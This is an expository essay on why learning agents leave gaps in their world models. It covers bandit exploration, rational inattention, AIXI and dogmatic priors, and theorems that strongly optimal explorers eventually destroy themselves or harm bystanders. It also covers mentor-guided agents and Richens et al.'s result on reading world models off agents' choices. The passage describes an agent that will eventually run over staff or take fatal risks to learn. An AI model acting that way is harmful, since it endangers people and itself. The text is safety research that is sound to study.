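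An agent's beliefs settle down because its possible posteriors average to its prior, so its probability for any claim has no predictable trend. Because that probability also stays between 0 and 1, it cannot keep making large swings forever. But it can settle at a value such as 0.3 if the agent stops making observations that would change it. So an agent whose beliefs have stopped changing has not necessarily learned the truth.

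We also can't infer from an agent's almost optimal performance whether it will learn everything relevant. Easley and Kiefer (1989) showed in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* that there is always a policy arbitrarily close to optimal that lets the agent learn every parameter the data can identify. Other policies just as close to optimal behave very differently in the long run.

In the lift example, with s = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and p = 0.05, trying the lift today lowers the robot's expected total by 0.225 points. If the robot schedules the same trial for 50 days from now, discounting shrinks the loss to about 0.001 points. Its expected score is then nearly identical to that of a robot that never tries the lift, but it eventually learns about the lift and the other robot doesn't. Real agents are only approximately optimal, and an occasional random choice may be enough to teach them something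 an exactly optimal agent would never learn.

### What changes for very patient agents

Incomplete learning in these models comes from discounting, so it should fade as γ approaches 1. Kelly (1981), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Discount Factor Near One*, studied this limit for arms that either succeed or fail at each attempt, with unknown success rates drawn independently from the same distribution. He showed that the optimal policy tends to a rule of least failures, under which the agent uses the arm that has failed the fewest times and, if several are tied, one of those with the most successes.

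An agent that follows this rule tries every arm infinitely often and learns every success rate, unless it finds an arm that never fails, in which case it has no reason to try the others. Any arm that can fail will eventually accumulate more failures than the others if the agent keeps using it, and the agent will then go back to one of them.

The least-failures rule applies only in the limit as γ approaches 1, though, and an agent with any γ below 1 behaves differently in the long run. According to Jacko, Kelly describes the optimal discounted policy as having three stages. The agent first follows the rule to gather information, then gradually departs from it, and finally always uses the same arm. A more patient agent spends longer in the first stage, so it is less likely to settle on the wrong arm, but the chance never reaches zero.

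A very patient agent will therefore mainly leave unlearned what it considers very unlikely to be useful, or what would take extremely long to learn. This is much less than an impatient agent would leave unlearned, but it can still be a lot if the world offers as many untried options as the site with 10,000 lifts.

An agent can also have a short horizon without being impatient. If there is a 1% chance each day that the operators will replace the robot, it should give tomorrow's rewards at most 99% of the weight of today's, even if it cares about all days equally. A known end date has a similar effect. Jacko describes a simple plan for testing two treatments on a fixed number of patients, T. Doctors first give each treatment to half of a trial group, then give the apparently better one to everybody else. With no prior reason to favour any success rate, the best size for the trial group is close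 to √(2T) when T is large. That is about 100 people out of 5,000 (2%), or about 1,000 out of 500,000 (0.2%). An agent with a longer horizon should therefore explore more in total but spend a smaller share of its time exploring.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, go further and argue that trying to eliminate the risk of settling on a worse option is often a mistake when the horizon is finite. They study an agent that always picks the option with the highest score, where the score is

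(successes + α)/(trials + β)

With α and β both zero, the agent follows the success rates it has seen and may abandon a good option after one or two failures. Suitable positive values make it wait for more evidence before giving up on an option. As the adjustment gets stronger, the chance of settling on a worse option falls exponentially, but the agent spends longer on options it should have dropped. The best setting balances these two effects and so leaves some chance of permanent error. In their numerical experiments, agents tuned this way matched or outperformed leading exploration methods. The size of the adjustment matters a great deal. In Jacko's calculations, policies that only follow the best record so far were among the worst because they committed to one option too early.

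### When further observations stop being worth the wait

Sometimes an agent can work out in advance when it should stop observing. In *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026) consider an agent that must travel to one of two rewards. It knows the value of one and receives noisy observations of the other at regular intervals, but it is penalized for delay.

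Suppose the noise in each observation has a standard deviation of σ. After j observations, the standard deviation of the agent's estimate is σ/√j, and one more observation can raise the expected value of its choice by at most

σ/√(2πj(j+1))

The gain is this large only if the two rewards currently look equally good. Otherwise it is smaller, because the new observation is less likely to change the agent's choice. The bound falls roughly in proportion to 1/j. The agent compares it with what it would lose by waiting for the next observation, minus the most it could lose in reaching the chosen reward. Once the bound is below this difference, the agent can ignore all later observations without lowering the value of its best policy.

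If the noise is 10 points and the margin is 0.5 points, observations after the eighth are unnecessary. If the margin is 0.05 points, the cutoff comes at the 80th. An agent that stops after eight observations is still uncertain, since its estimate has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points.

This is a sufficient condition, so an optimal agent may well stop earlier. It also applies only if the noise is constant, the agent's beliefs don't affect how it moves, and the cost of waiting for one observation exceeds the maximum cost of reaching a reward. If the waiting cost is lower, the theorem gives no cutoff.

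### A world that keeps changing

In the examples so far, the facts don't change, so each observation stays useful indefinitely. In a changing world, an agent has to keep spending resources on new observations just to avoid knowing less over time.

In *Persistence, patience and costly information acquisition*, Davies (2026) models an agent that tracks a single changing quantity. Suppose the quantity is the sideways position of a guide rail in the warehouse floor, which shifts a little every day. Each day's position is ρ times the previous day's position plus a random shock with variance σ², where the persistence ρ is between 0 and 1. The robot chooses how precisely to measure the position, then steers by its best estimate and loses points equal to the square of its error.

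V is the variance of the robot's estimate after the measurement, which is also its expected loss for the day. Precision is one divided by variance, and each extra unit of precision costs c. The robot discounts future costs by γ (Davies writes δ). Its best policy is to keep its uncertainty at the level V that solves

1/V² − γρ²/(ρ²V+σ²)² = 1/c

To see where this comes from, multiply both sides by c and move the second term to the right:

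c/V² = 1 + γρ² × c/(ρ²V+σ²)²

The left side is the cost, per unit of reduction, of reducing V slightly. The 1 on the right is the saving in today's expected loss. The last term is the saving on tomorrow's measurement. The robot's uncertainty before it measures tomorrow will be ρ²V+σ², so a smaller V today leaves less uncertainty to remove tomorrow. The robot should keep reducing V until the cost equals the two savings combined.

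Suppose σ² = 1 and γ = 0.9, and let ρ approach 1, so that the rail drifts without being pulled back towards any average position. V is about 0.89 when c = 1 and about 0.10 when c = 0.01. Reducing the information cost c by a factor of 100 therefore cuts the robot's uncertainty V to about a ninth. For small c, V is close to the square root of c. Lowering c always reduces V, but V reaches zero only if c is zero.

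Patience helps much less here than it does in a fixed world. With c = 1, a robot that cares only about today keeps V at 1, and one with γ = 0.9 keeps it at 0.89. As γ approaches 1, V falls only to 0.88. What the robot learns about the rail today is soon out of date, so caring about the distant future gives it little extra reason to learn.

Persistence has two opposing effects. If the rail's position carries over more from one day to the next, a measurement remains useful for longer, so the robot measures more precisely. But past shocks also carry over, which leaves more uncertainty. Davies shows that the second effect outweighs the first when persistence is high. If the information cost c is high enough, the robot stops measuring altogether and knows only the rail's average position and how far it usually strays from that average. With ρ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and γ = 0.9, this happens once c reaches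 about 2.3.

In Davies's model, the robot's long-run uncertainty doesn't depend on how much it knew at the start. Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, shows that initial knowledge can affect long-run uncertainty if each update also has a fixed cost, such as the time it takes to set up the instruments. In his model, the world switches at random between two states, and the agent chooses both when to update and what to find out. Eventually, it either stops learning or settles into updating at regular intervals.

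Whether an agent keeps learning can depend on its initial beliefs. In what Barilla calls a "learning trap", an agent that starts out poorly informed never learns anything, although it would have kept learning forever if it had started out better informed. This is probably because an agent whose knowledge has faded a little can restore it at a modest cost, whereas one that starts with almost none has to acquire all of it at once. Barilla applies the model to investors who face the same costs and have the same goals. Some who start out uninformed stay that way and only ever buy a safe asset, while others who start out informed keep their information up to date and earn higher returns from risky assets.

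The simple Gittins rule also fails when options can change while the agent isn't using them. Jacko writes that Whittle proposed a similar index for these "restless" problems in 1988 and acknowledged that it would not always be optimal.

### Limits of attention and memory

Even if every observation were free, an agent could process only so much information. In 2003, the economist Christopher Sims proposed a model of this limit that became known as rational inattention. The agent can observe anything, but it can take in only a limited number of bits per period, and it decides how to use them. As Barilla notes, this differs from models of "inattentiveness", in which every observation has a fixed cost. That fixed cost leads an agent to observe rarely, while an agent with limited capacity may observe constantly but with some imprecision.

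When uncertainty follows a bell curve, one bit can cut the variance to a quarter. Suppose the robot takes in one bit a day about the drifting rail, with ρ = σ² = 1. Each night the variance rises from V to V + 1, and the next day's bit cuts it to a quarter, so V settles where V = (V + 1)/4, which is 1/3. With two bits a day V is 1/15, and with four it is 1/255. V falls quickly with each extra bit, but no finite number of bits reduces it to zero.

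An agent with limited capacity may also ignore some relevant facts altogether. Suppose the robot faces three new unknowns every morning. If it ignores them, it loses an average of 16, 4 and 1 points respectively, and each bit of information it takes in about one of them cuts the loss from that unknown to a quarter. The first bit should go to the largest, cutting its loss from 16 to 4. The next two should be split equally between the first two unknowns, cutting both losses to 1. A robot that can take in only three bits a day should therefore never look at the third unknown, even though it is relevant and the robot could observe it at any time.

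Memory imposes a similar limit. If the robot can store the condition of 1,000 shelves and the warehouse has 10,000, it does best to remember the shelves it is likely to use soon and to relearn the others when it needs them. The gaps in its knowledge therefore change as it moves around the warehouse.

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world will always exceed what an agent can represent, so the agent has to rely on approximations and keep learning. This is a hypothesis about the problems agents face, not a theorem, but there is a simple argument for it. An agent's world includes itself and other agents. A robot cannot store a full copy of ten other robots' memories if each is as large as its own, and this remains true if every robot's memory doubles.

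### Whether falling costs close the gaps that matter

An agent arguably needs only a world model good enough for its decisions, not a complete one. As observation takes fewer resources and the agent's capacity grows, the remaining gaps in its model should matter less, even if there are always infinitely many.

The models mostly support this. In the example with three unknowns, going from three bits to six cuts the total loss from 3 points to 0.75, and the robot starts attending to the unknown it had ignored. In Barilla's investment example, learning traps disappear when the fixed cost of information becomes negligible. Faster trials have the same effect as greater patience. With γ = 0.9 per day and s = 0.5, the robot tries a lift only if p is above 0.09. If a trial takes an hour instead of a day, γ per trial rises to about 0.996, and the threshold falls to about 0.004. A system that runs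 experiments quickly will therefore investigate many possibilities that a slower one with the same goals would rightly ignore.

The robot can't observe shocks that haven't happened yet, so even if measuring the rail were free, its forecast for tomorrow would still have a variance of at least σ². This uncertainty affects its choices if it has to commit to a route a day ahead. The uncertainty will grow if the robot's surroundings become less predictable, which could well happen if they include other systems that are also getting faster.

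The reply also assumes that the agent can judge which gaps matter. If a lift works but a robot mistakenly puts the probability of that at 0.001, the robot will try the lift only if a trial takes well under an hour. If the robot's model rules out a working lift, it won't try the lift no matter how little time a trial takes.

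## Exploration in unrestricted and dangerous environments

When the warehouse robot decided whether to try a lift, its model covered everything that might be true of the lift, and a failed trial would cost it only a day's earnings. Theorists have also studied agents that rule out almost nothing about their environment and can be ruined by a single action.

### AIXI

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal of intelligence with unlimited computing power. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, where an environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history. Its prior assigns every one of these environments a nonzero probability, with more for those that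 have shorter programs. AIXI updates by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so nobody can build it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that a program could at best get ever closer to a version that accepts slightly worse actions. AIXI is still useful for thinking about gaps in world models because, if the world is computable, its model is never misspecified. The model includes hypotheses about humidity and everything else from the start, so any relevant gap that lasts must come from what AIXI chooses not to try.

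AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it is not guaranteed to do so for the actions it avoids. This puts it in a worse position than a system that only predicts. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that changing the programming language in which a pure predictor measures program length changes its number of errors on a computable sequence by at most a constant. The predictor receives the data that would correct it whatever it believes, whereas an agent has to act to get such data, and under some priors it expects the necessary actions to lose too much reward.

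### A prior that rules out exploration

Leike and Hutter's main example is the dogmatic prior, which can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "always use the ramp", however foolish the policy is.

The construction starts with an ordinary prior over all computable environments and adds one special environment. As long as the robot uses the ramp, the special environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. The first time the robot does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there. For a small number ε, the dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/(1+ε) and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/(1+ε).

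If ε = 0.01, the weights are about 99% and 1%. Suppose the robot has learned that the ramp earns 0.5 a day. Both parts of the prior give the same value for the ramp, so the robot values staying on it at 0.5. Leaving the ramp is worth 0 with 99% probability and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most about 0.01. The robot will stay on the ramp unless it comes to expect almost nothing from it.

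Experience on the ramp doesn't weaken this belief. The special environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions while the robot stays there, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights at 99% and 1%. The robot could get evidence against the threat only by leaving the ramp.

An agent with a dogmatic prior can get stuck in any routine that yields some reward. Leike and Hutter give the example of a task with a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit. A dogmatic AIXI might predict only one bit in three correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right. Giving weight to future rewards makes the problem worse. An AIXI that maximizes only its next reward predicts well in this task, because the threat of later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

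Leike and Hutter say that we should consider this prior unnatural, and it is strange to be 99% sure of a particular catastrophe without any evidence. But a rule that excludes such priors is hard to state. One might require the programming language behind the prior to be easy to translate to and from some standard language. But translation is easy in both directions here. With ε = 0.01, programs written in the standard language need only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. In the other direction, the extra bits mainly describe the policy and ε, and "always use the ramp" is a short description. The rule also leaves open which language should be the standard.

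The dogmatic prior therefore shows that Bayesian updating and maximising expected reward don't guarantee exploration, but we can't infer much from it about how often real agents would get stuck this way. Milder versions are easy to find among people. For example, someone who grows up hearing that a certain mushroom is deadly never tastes it, and so never gets first-hand evidence against the warning.

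### Asymptotic optimality

Theorists judge whether an agent explores enough by comparing it with an agent that knows the true environment. The agent's shortfall at any time is the expected discounted reward of the best policy minus that of its own policy, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall tends to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over all steps so far tends to zero. A robot that uses the wrong lift on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on could meet the weak standard but not the strong one.

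Both standards measure how far the agent falls short of the best it could do from its current position. If the robot has fallen down a lift shaft and can no longer earn any reward, its shortfall is zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, acknowledge that an agent that destroys itself on the first step counts as asymptotically optimal.

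No agent could meet a standard of optimality that counted early mistakes. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Whatever rule the agent follows, there is a computable environment in which that rule does badly and the agent can never recover. So the most we can ask in general is that the agent eventually acts as well as it can from the situation it has reached.

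AIXI fails even this test, and it doesn't need a dogmatic prior to do so. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example that is easy to adapt to the warehouse. The ramp earns 0.5 a day. The lift earns nothing until engineers repair it, and 1 a day from then on. The robot gives a probability of 1/4 to the lift already working, 1/4 to a repair on some later day (the sooner the likelier), and 1/2 to the lift never working. With γ = 0.9, trying the lift on the first day and going back to the ramp if it fails is worth

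0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.59

which is better than the 0.5 from never trying. But suppose the robot tries the lift on day 100 and it still doesn't work. The probability that it will ever work is now below 1%, and another trial is worth at most 0.46. The robot stays on the ramp from then on. If the engineers repair the lift on day 101, the robot will earn half of what it could for the rest of its life.

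Laurent Orseau proved that this happens to every agent that maximises expected reward on a prior covering all computable environments, and called it the "good enough effect". Leike gives a short proof using an environment where the familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 and each exploration brings a run of zero rewards. The runs get longer over time, and each covers nearly all of the future that the agent cares about. If the agent explored infinitely often, it would correctly learn that exploring is worth almost nothing. It would also always give at least some fixed probability to the true environment, where the familiar action gives 0.5, so it would consider that action better. An agent that maximises expected reward never chooses an option it considers worse, so at some point it stops exploring for good. Another computable environment is identical up to that point, but exploring then starts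 to give a reward of 1 forever. The agent does not explore again there, so its shortfall stays at one half.

The result depends on which environments the prior includes. A Bayesian agent does become strongly optimal if the prior includes only environments with finitely many states, each of which the agent can always reach from any other, and if the agent becomes more far-sighted over time. With a constant discount factor, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these environments.

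### Agents that explore enough

Other agents do meet these standards, because they sometimes explore when their own expected reward would be higher if they didn't.

One of them uses Thompson sampling, an old method for bandit problems. The agent draws an environment at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then draws again. Its probability for the true environment never falls to zero, so it keeps drawing that environment and learning what the best policy achieves. If it draws an environment that leads it to expect too much reward, it acts on that expectation and finds that it is wrong. Leike proves that the agent's expected shortfall tends to zero. He also shows that the agent is not strongly optimal, because it sometimes follows a mistaken draw for several steps when it would do better to stop.

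This exploration can lose a great deal of reward. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.95, and exactly one of 100 others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises expected reward pulls the first lever forever. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 levers on average before it finds the best one, and then needs nearly a thousand more pulls to make up the lost reward.

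BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, looks for information more directly. It ignores reward and explores to maximize its expected information gain whenever that gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its horizon doesn't grow too quickly.

The strong standard was harder to meet. Leike and Hutter listed it as impossible in 2015, but the proof they cited covers only deterministic policies, which always take the same action after the same history. An agent that randomises can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring shrinks to zero. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t on day t, it will explore about 14 times on average in the first million days.

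Cohen and colleagues used this in their 2019 paper to build Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length. At each step, the probability that it takes the next action of a given m-step expedition is

min{1/(m²(m+1)), η × expected information gain}

where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. Otherwise, Inq is more likely to go on an expedition the more it expects to learn from it. It decides afresh at every step whether to continue, so long expeditions don't force it to give up large amounts of reward.

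Inq's exploration fades because its prior has finite entropy, which limits how much information it can expect to gain over its lifetime. If the entropy is 20 bits, Inq can expect to complete at most ten separate expeditions with an expected gain of 2 bits each. As the remaining information runs out, the probability of exploring tends to zero, Inq's predictions about every course of action become accurate over any fixed horizon, and its shortfall disappears. The proof requires that Inq doesn't become increasingly far-sighted. Like AIXI, Inq is not computable, and no computable policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. On small grids without traps, a simplified version of Inq did about as well as BayesExp, and it did better than Thompson sampling on the larger of the two grid sizes.

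### Why thorough exploration is fatal

Cohen and colleagues also studied such agents in environments with traps in a 2020 paper. They proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Such an agent will therefore eventually be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction.

The theorem has one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven, which is that no course of action brings the agent close to the maximum reward for the rest of time. Maximum reward on many separate days is allowed. An agent that had found a heaven could safely stop exploring, since nothing could be better. But the theorem also holds for Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq when there is a heaven, because they explore anyway. (For agents that are only weakly optimal, the conclusion is a little weaker. The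 event either happens or stops being accessible on a regular basis.)

The first step of the proof is a lemma called Try Everything. Suppose a robot passes an open lift shaft every day and drives into it only finitely often, perhaps never. There is a computable environment that matches the real one except that the next drive into the shaft brings maximum reward forever. The robot's observations are the same in both. In the alternative environment, the robot passes up maximum reward every day for something clearly worse, so its shortfall never disappears. But a strongly optimal agent's shortfall has to disappear in every computable environment, so a strongly optimal robot must drive into the shaft infinitely often, or for as long as it is able to. The same argument applies to any computable sequence of actions in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

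If some sequence of actions destroys the robot with probability at least ε each time, the chance that it survives n attempts is at most (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. If the opportunity keeps recurring, the robot makes infinitely many attempts, so its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorem applies to any event, not only those that harm the agent. If a strongly optimal robot can run over a member of staff, it will eventually do so unless it loses the opportunity.

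The other possible outcome, being "incapacitated", may be less bad than the word suggests. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself, and they compare this to mental hospitals that keep pens away from patients. That is plausible for an agent with access to the whole world. But if engineers fence off the lift shaft, the robot loses one way of destroying itself without giving up anything useful. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could work for centuries before it tries a particular fatal action.

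Cohen and colleagues conclude that AIXI behaves reasonably when it decides that more exploration isn't worth the risk. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous.

### The price of a fatal trial

The theorem is about agents that have to try everything. An agent that weighs costs and benefits can refuse a trial, and we can calculate when it should by adding danger to the earlier lift example. As before, the ramp earns s a day, and with probability p the lift earns 1 a day. But now there is also a probability q that the first trial destroys the robot, which then earns nothing ever again. With the remaining probability, 1−p−q, the lift is useless but harmless, and the robot goes back to the ramp the next day. The trial is worthwhile if

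p + (1−p−q)γs > s, which rearranges to p > [s(1−γ) + qγs]/(1−γs)

With s = 0.5, the lowest p that justifies a trial is:

| Discount factor γ | Harmless trial (q = 0) | q = 0.02 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.101 |

As the robot becomes more patient, the threshold for a dangerous trial stops falling near q, unlike the threshold for a harmless one. A patient robot gives more weight to the lasting benefit of a good lift, but also to everything it would lose by being destroyed, so patience no longer removes the reason to abstain.

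For other values of s, the threshold tends to qs/(1−s) as γ approaches 1. A robot that earns 0.9 a day should attempt a lift with a 2% risk of destruction only if the lift has at least an 18% chance of working. If the robot earns only 0.1 a day, a 0.2% chance is enough. An agent with little to lose should therefore investigate dangerous questions that an agent doing well has good reason to leave open.

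A careful agent may still take fatal risks. Suppose there are many such lifts, each with p = 0.05 and q = 0.02, and the robot earns 0.5 and is very patient. It should try the lifts one after another, even though it has a 29% chance of being destroyed before it finds a good one. Unlike an asymptotically optimal agent, it stops when it finds a good lift.

Leike states the resulting dilemma in a sentence that the philosopher Toby Ord suggested to him: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." An agent that insists on learning everything relevant by experiment will take fatal risks if there are any. An agent that avoids those risks will keep some gaps in its world model, however capable or patient it is, unless it can fill them some other way.

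### Learning without taking the risk

An agent can often rely on safe evidence instead of trying something dangerous. The child who wondered about flying could have dropped a stone, watched what happens to people who fall, or learned some physics. None of this would satisfy the strong standard, because there is a computable environment in which stones fall and this particular child flies. But a practical agent only needs enough evidence to make that possibility unlikely enough to ignore.

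Simulation is one source of such evidence. Suppose the robot tests each lift in a simulator that flags 90% of the fatal ones and none of the others. A lift that passes has a 0.2% risk of being fatal instead of 2%, and the lowest p at which a very patient robot should try the lift falls by about the same factor. But a simulator is a world model with gaps. If lifts fail because of humidity and the simulator doesn't include humidity, every fatal lift passes and the risk is still 2%.

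The robot can also watch another robot use the lift, which moves the risk to that robot. If one robot in a fleet of 100 tries the lift and all of them can use what it learns, the fleet risks one robot's earnings for a possible gain to all 100. With s = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the lowest p that justifies the trial for a very patient fleet falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. A software agent with many copies may be in a similar position, so traps might deter it from filling a gap in its model much less than they would deter a single robot. The advantage disappears if the disaster affects every copy. If a faulty lift would burn down the warehouse with the whole fleet inside, the threshold goes back to 0.02.

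A third approach is to take only actions that the agent can probably undo. The robot might drive halfway into the lift while attached to a cable. Leike shows how much easier the problem becomes when mistakes are reversible. He calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has behaved as badly as possible can still regain nearly all of its future value by switching to the best policy, with the loss shrinking to zero over time. In a recoverable environment with suitable discounting, a Thompson sampler's average loss per step compared with the best policy tends to zero.

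But the agent has to know which actions it can undo, and that knowledge is part of the same incomplete world model. Someone else can help by making the environment safer. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children, whose parents try to ensure that a child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child leaves home, it should know enough to recognise the unknown dangers it must not investigate. However, parents can only protect a child from dangers they know about or happen to avoid.

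### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues also designed Mentee, an agent that maximises expected reward most of the time and never explores on its own. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human operator, and observes what happens. It has one prior over environments and another over how the mentor behaves. The more it expects to learn about the environment or the mentor's behaviour by observing, the more likely it is to hand over control.

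Mentee's probability of handing control to the mentor tends to zero because both priors have finite entropy, which is also why Inq's exploration fades. In the limit, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, and unlike an agent that only imitates, it may do better. According to the paper, all stronger guarantees known at the time for general computable environments lead to destruction or incapacitation.

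The test environment for Mentee was a 10 by 10 grid with walls, traps and dispensers. A dispenser gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, while an agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it gave the mentor control on about 7% of steps. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps.

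The experiment shows that a little help from a weak mentor can be enough, at least on a small grid. It doesn't show that Mentee uses the same information better than the other agents, because they had no mentor to warn them about the traps. A fairer comparison would let them watch the mentor too.

Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor. Mentee may also enter a trap while trying to earn reward, if it generalises badly from what it has seen. If the best dispenser is at the end of a corridor that the mentor never enters, Mentee may never find it, because it is only guaranteed to match the mentor.

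An alternative is to let the agent explore by itself while the mentor blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better if the mentor can recognise danger in time, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But a mentor may avoid a complicated and deadly sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them. If the agent began that sequence, the mentor might not know to stop it.

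## What an agent's competence implies about its world model

The theorems so far show what an agent with gaps in its world model would investigate. Other theorems show what an agent must know if it already succeeds at many tasks.

The most famous early result of this kind is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Its slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, but the theorem proves much less. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), it shows that under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always take the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby treat this fixed rule as the model, but the rule can be to do the same thing in every state. For example, if a warehouse stays at the right temperature with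 the heater always on, a heater stuck on is a perfect regulator, even though it contains no information about the building.

Savage's work in decision theory shows that an agent with consistent enough preferences acts as if it had a particular set of beliefs, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues got a result about the true environment by assuming that the agent succeeds at many different goals.

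### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states. A transition probability, P, is the chance that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state, such as the chance that the warehouse robot's wheels slip when it drives at the ramp. A world model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in order. "Collect the pallet, take it upstairs and return to the charger" has depth 3. If a goal lets the agent choose between several sequences, its depth is the length of the longest one.

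The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible performance. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1−δ times the highest probability any policy could achieve. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time, this robot must succeed at least 72% of the time.

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose an engineer wants to find the robot's estimate of its chance of slipping on the ramp. She picks a number k and tells the robot to do one of two things. It can honk, then drive at the ramp 20 times and slip at most k times, or it can flash its lights, then drive at the ramp 20 times and slip more than k times. The robot can't influence how often it slips, so it does best by picking the likelier alternative, and its first action shows which one it picked.

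If P = 0.1, the chance of at most one slip in 20 attempts is 39%, and the chance of at most two is 68%. An optimal robot will therefore flash its lights when k is 0 or 1 and honk when k is 2 or more. The engineer sees the switch at 2 and estimates P as 2/20, or 0.1, though the switch shows only that P is between about 0.08 and 0.13. She needs to see only the robot's first action for each k, not its driving at the ramp.

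A robot with δ = 0.1 may choose the less likely alternative only if it is at least 90% as likely as the other. No k here meets that condition, so this robot also switches at 2. With δ = 0.5, the robot might honk when k is 1, since 39% is more than half of 61%. The engineer would then estimate P as 0.05.

The engineer can recover a model of the whole environment by asking similar questions about every transition. In this sense, the agent "contains" a world model. Richens and colleagues add that the agent may not use this model for planning, and that the theorem supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

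### How accurate the model must be

In m attempts, the number of slips averages mP and has a standard deviation of √(mP(1−P)). The proof shows that the point at which the robot switches is within √(mP(1−P)/(1−δ)) of that average. Each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening signal takes one, so m attempts make a goal of depth n = 2m+1. Dividing by m gives the bound on the error in the engineer's estimate of P:

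error ≤ √(2P(1−P)/((n−1)(1−δ)))

With δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is:

| True probability P | n = 50 | n = 500 | n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.106 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.020 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 0.0021 | 0.0007 |

The error shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals, even if it often fails at them. An agent with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, has the same error bound at depth 442 as an agent with δ = 0.1 at depth 50.

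The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P = 0.001, the error at depth 50 can be nearly seven times P, so an estimate of zero is well within the bound. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent may not need to learn some low-probability transitions.

Suppose the robot drops its pallet on the ramp once in 1,000 trips. A robot that thinks drops are impossible will answer the engineer's questions about them exactly as an optimal robot would, as long as she asks about fewer than 693 attempts. At 693 or more, at least one drop is more likely than none, so their answers can differ.

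Some other goals would expose the mistake much sooner. If the robot can succeed either by dropping a pallet on one trip or by slipping on four trips in a row, the drop is ten times more likely (0.001 versus 0.1⁴), but the mistaken robot will try for the slips. So an agent that was competent at every goal of depth 50 might have to know more about rare events than the bound suggests. But people rarely set goals like this. They usually want the robot to avoid drops, and such goals are weak tests of whether it knows the risk. If a second route has no risk of drops, a robot that ignores the difference and uses the ramp will still meet the standard of δ = 0.1, unless its goal requires more than 105 trips in a row without a drop.

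### Agents that look only one step ahead

The theorem requires a depth greater than 1. Richens and colleagues also studied myopic agents, which they define as agents that are optimal at every goal they must achieve in the next step. They proved that an observer cannot use such an agent's choices to put a useful bound on any transition probability.

A myopic robot that has to reach the packing bay in one step only needs to know which action is most likely to get it there. Choosing the ramp over the lift is right whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.002 and 0.001. The proof uses an extreme case, an environment where every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

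In a more ordinary environment, a myopic agent still has to know which actions are better than others, which is itself some knowledge of the world. The result also doesn't rule out a myopic agent having a detailed model, for example because its developers trained it on prediction first. Making an agent myopic removes one reason to think it has a good world model, but doesn't guarantee that it lacks one.

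### The experiment

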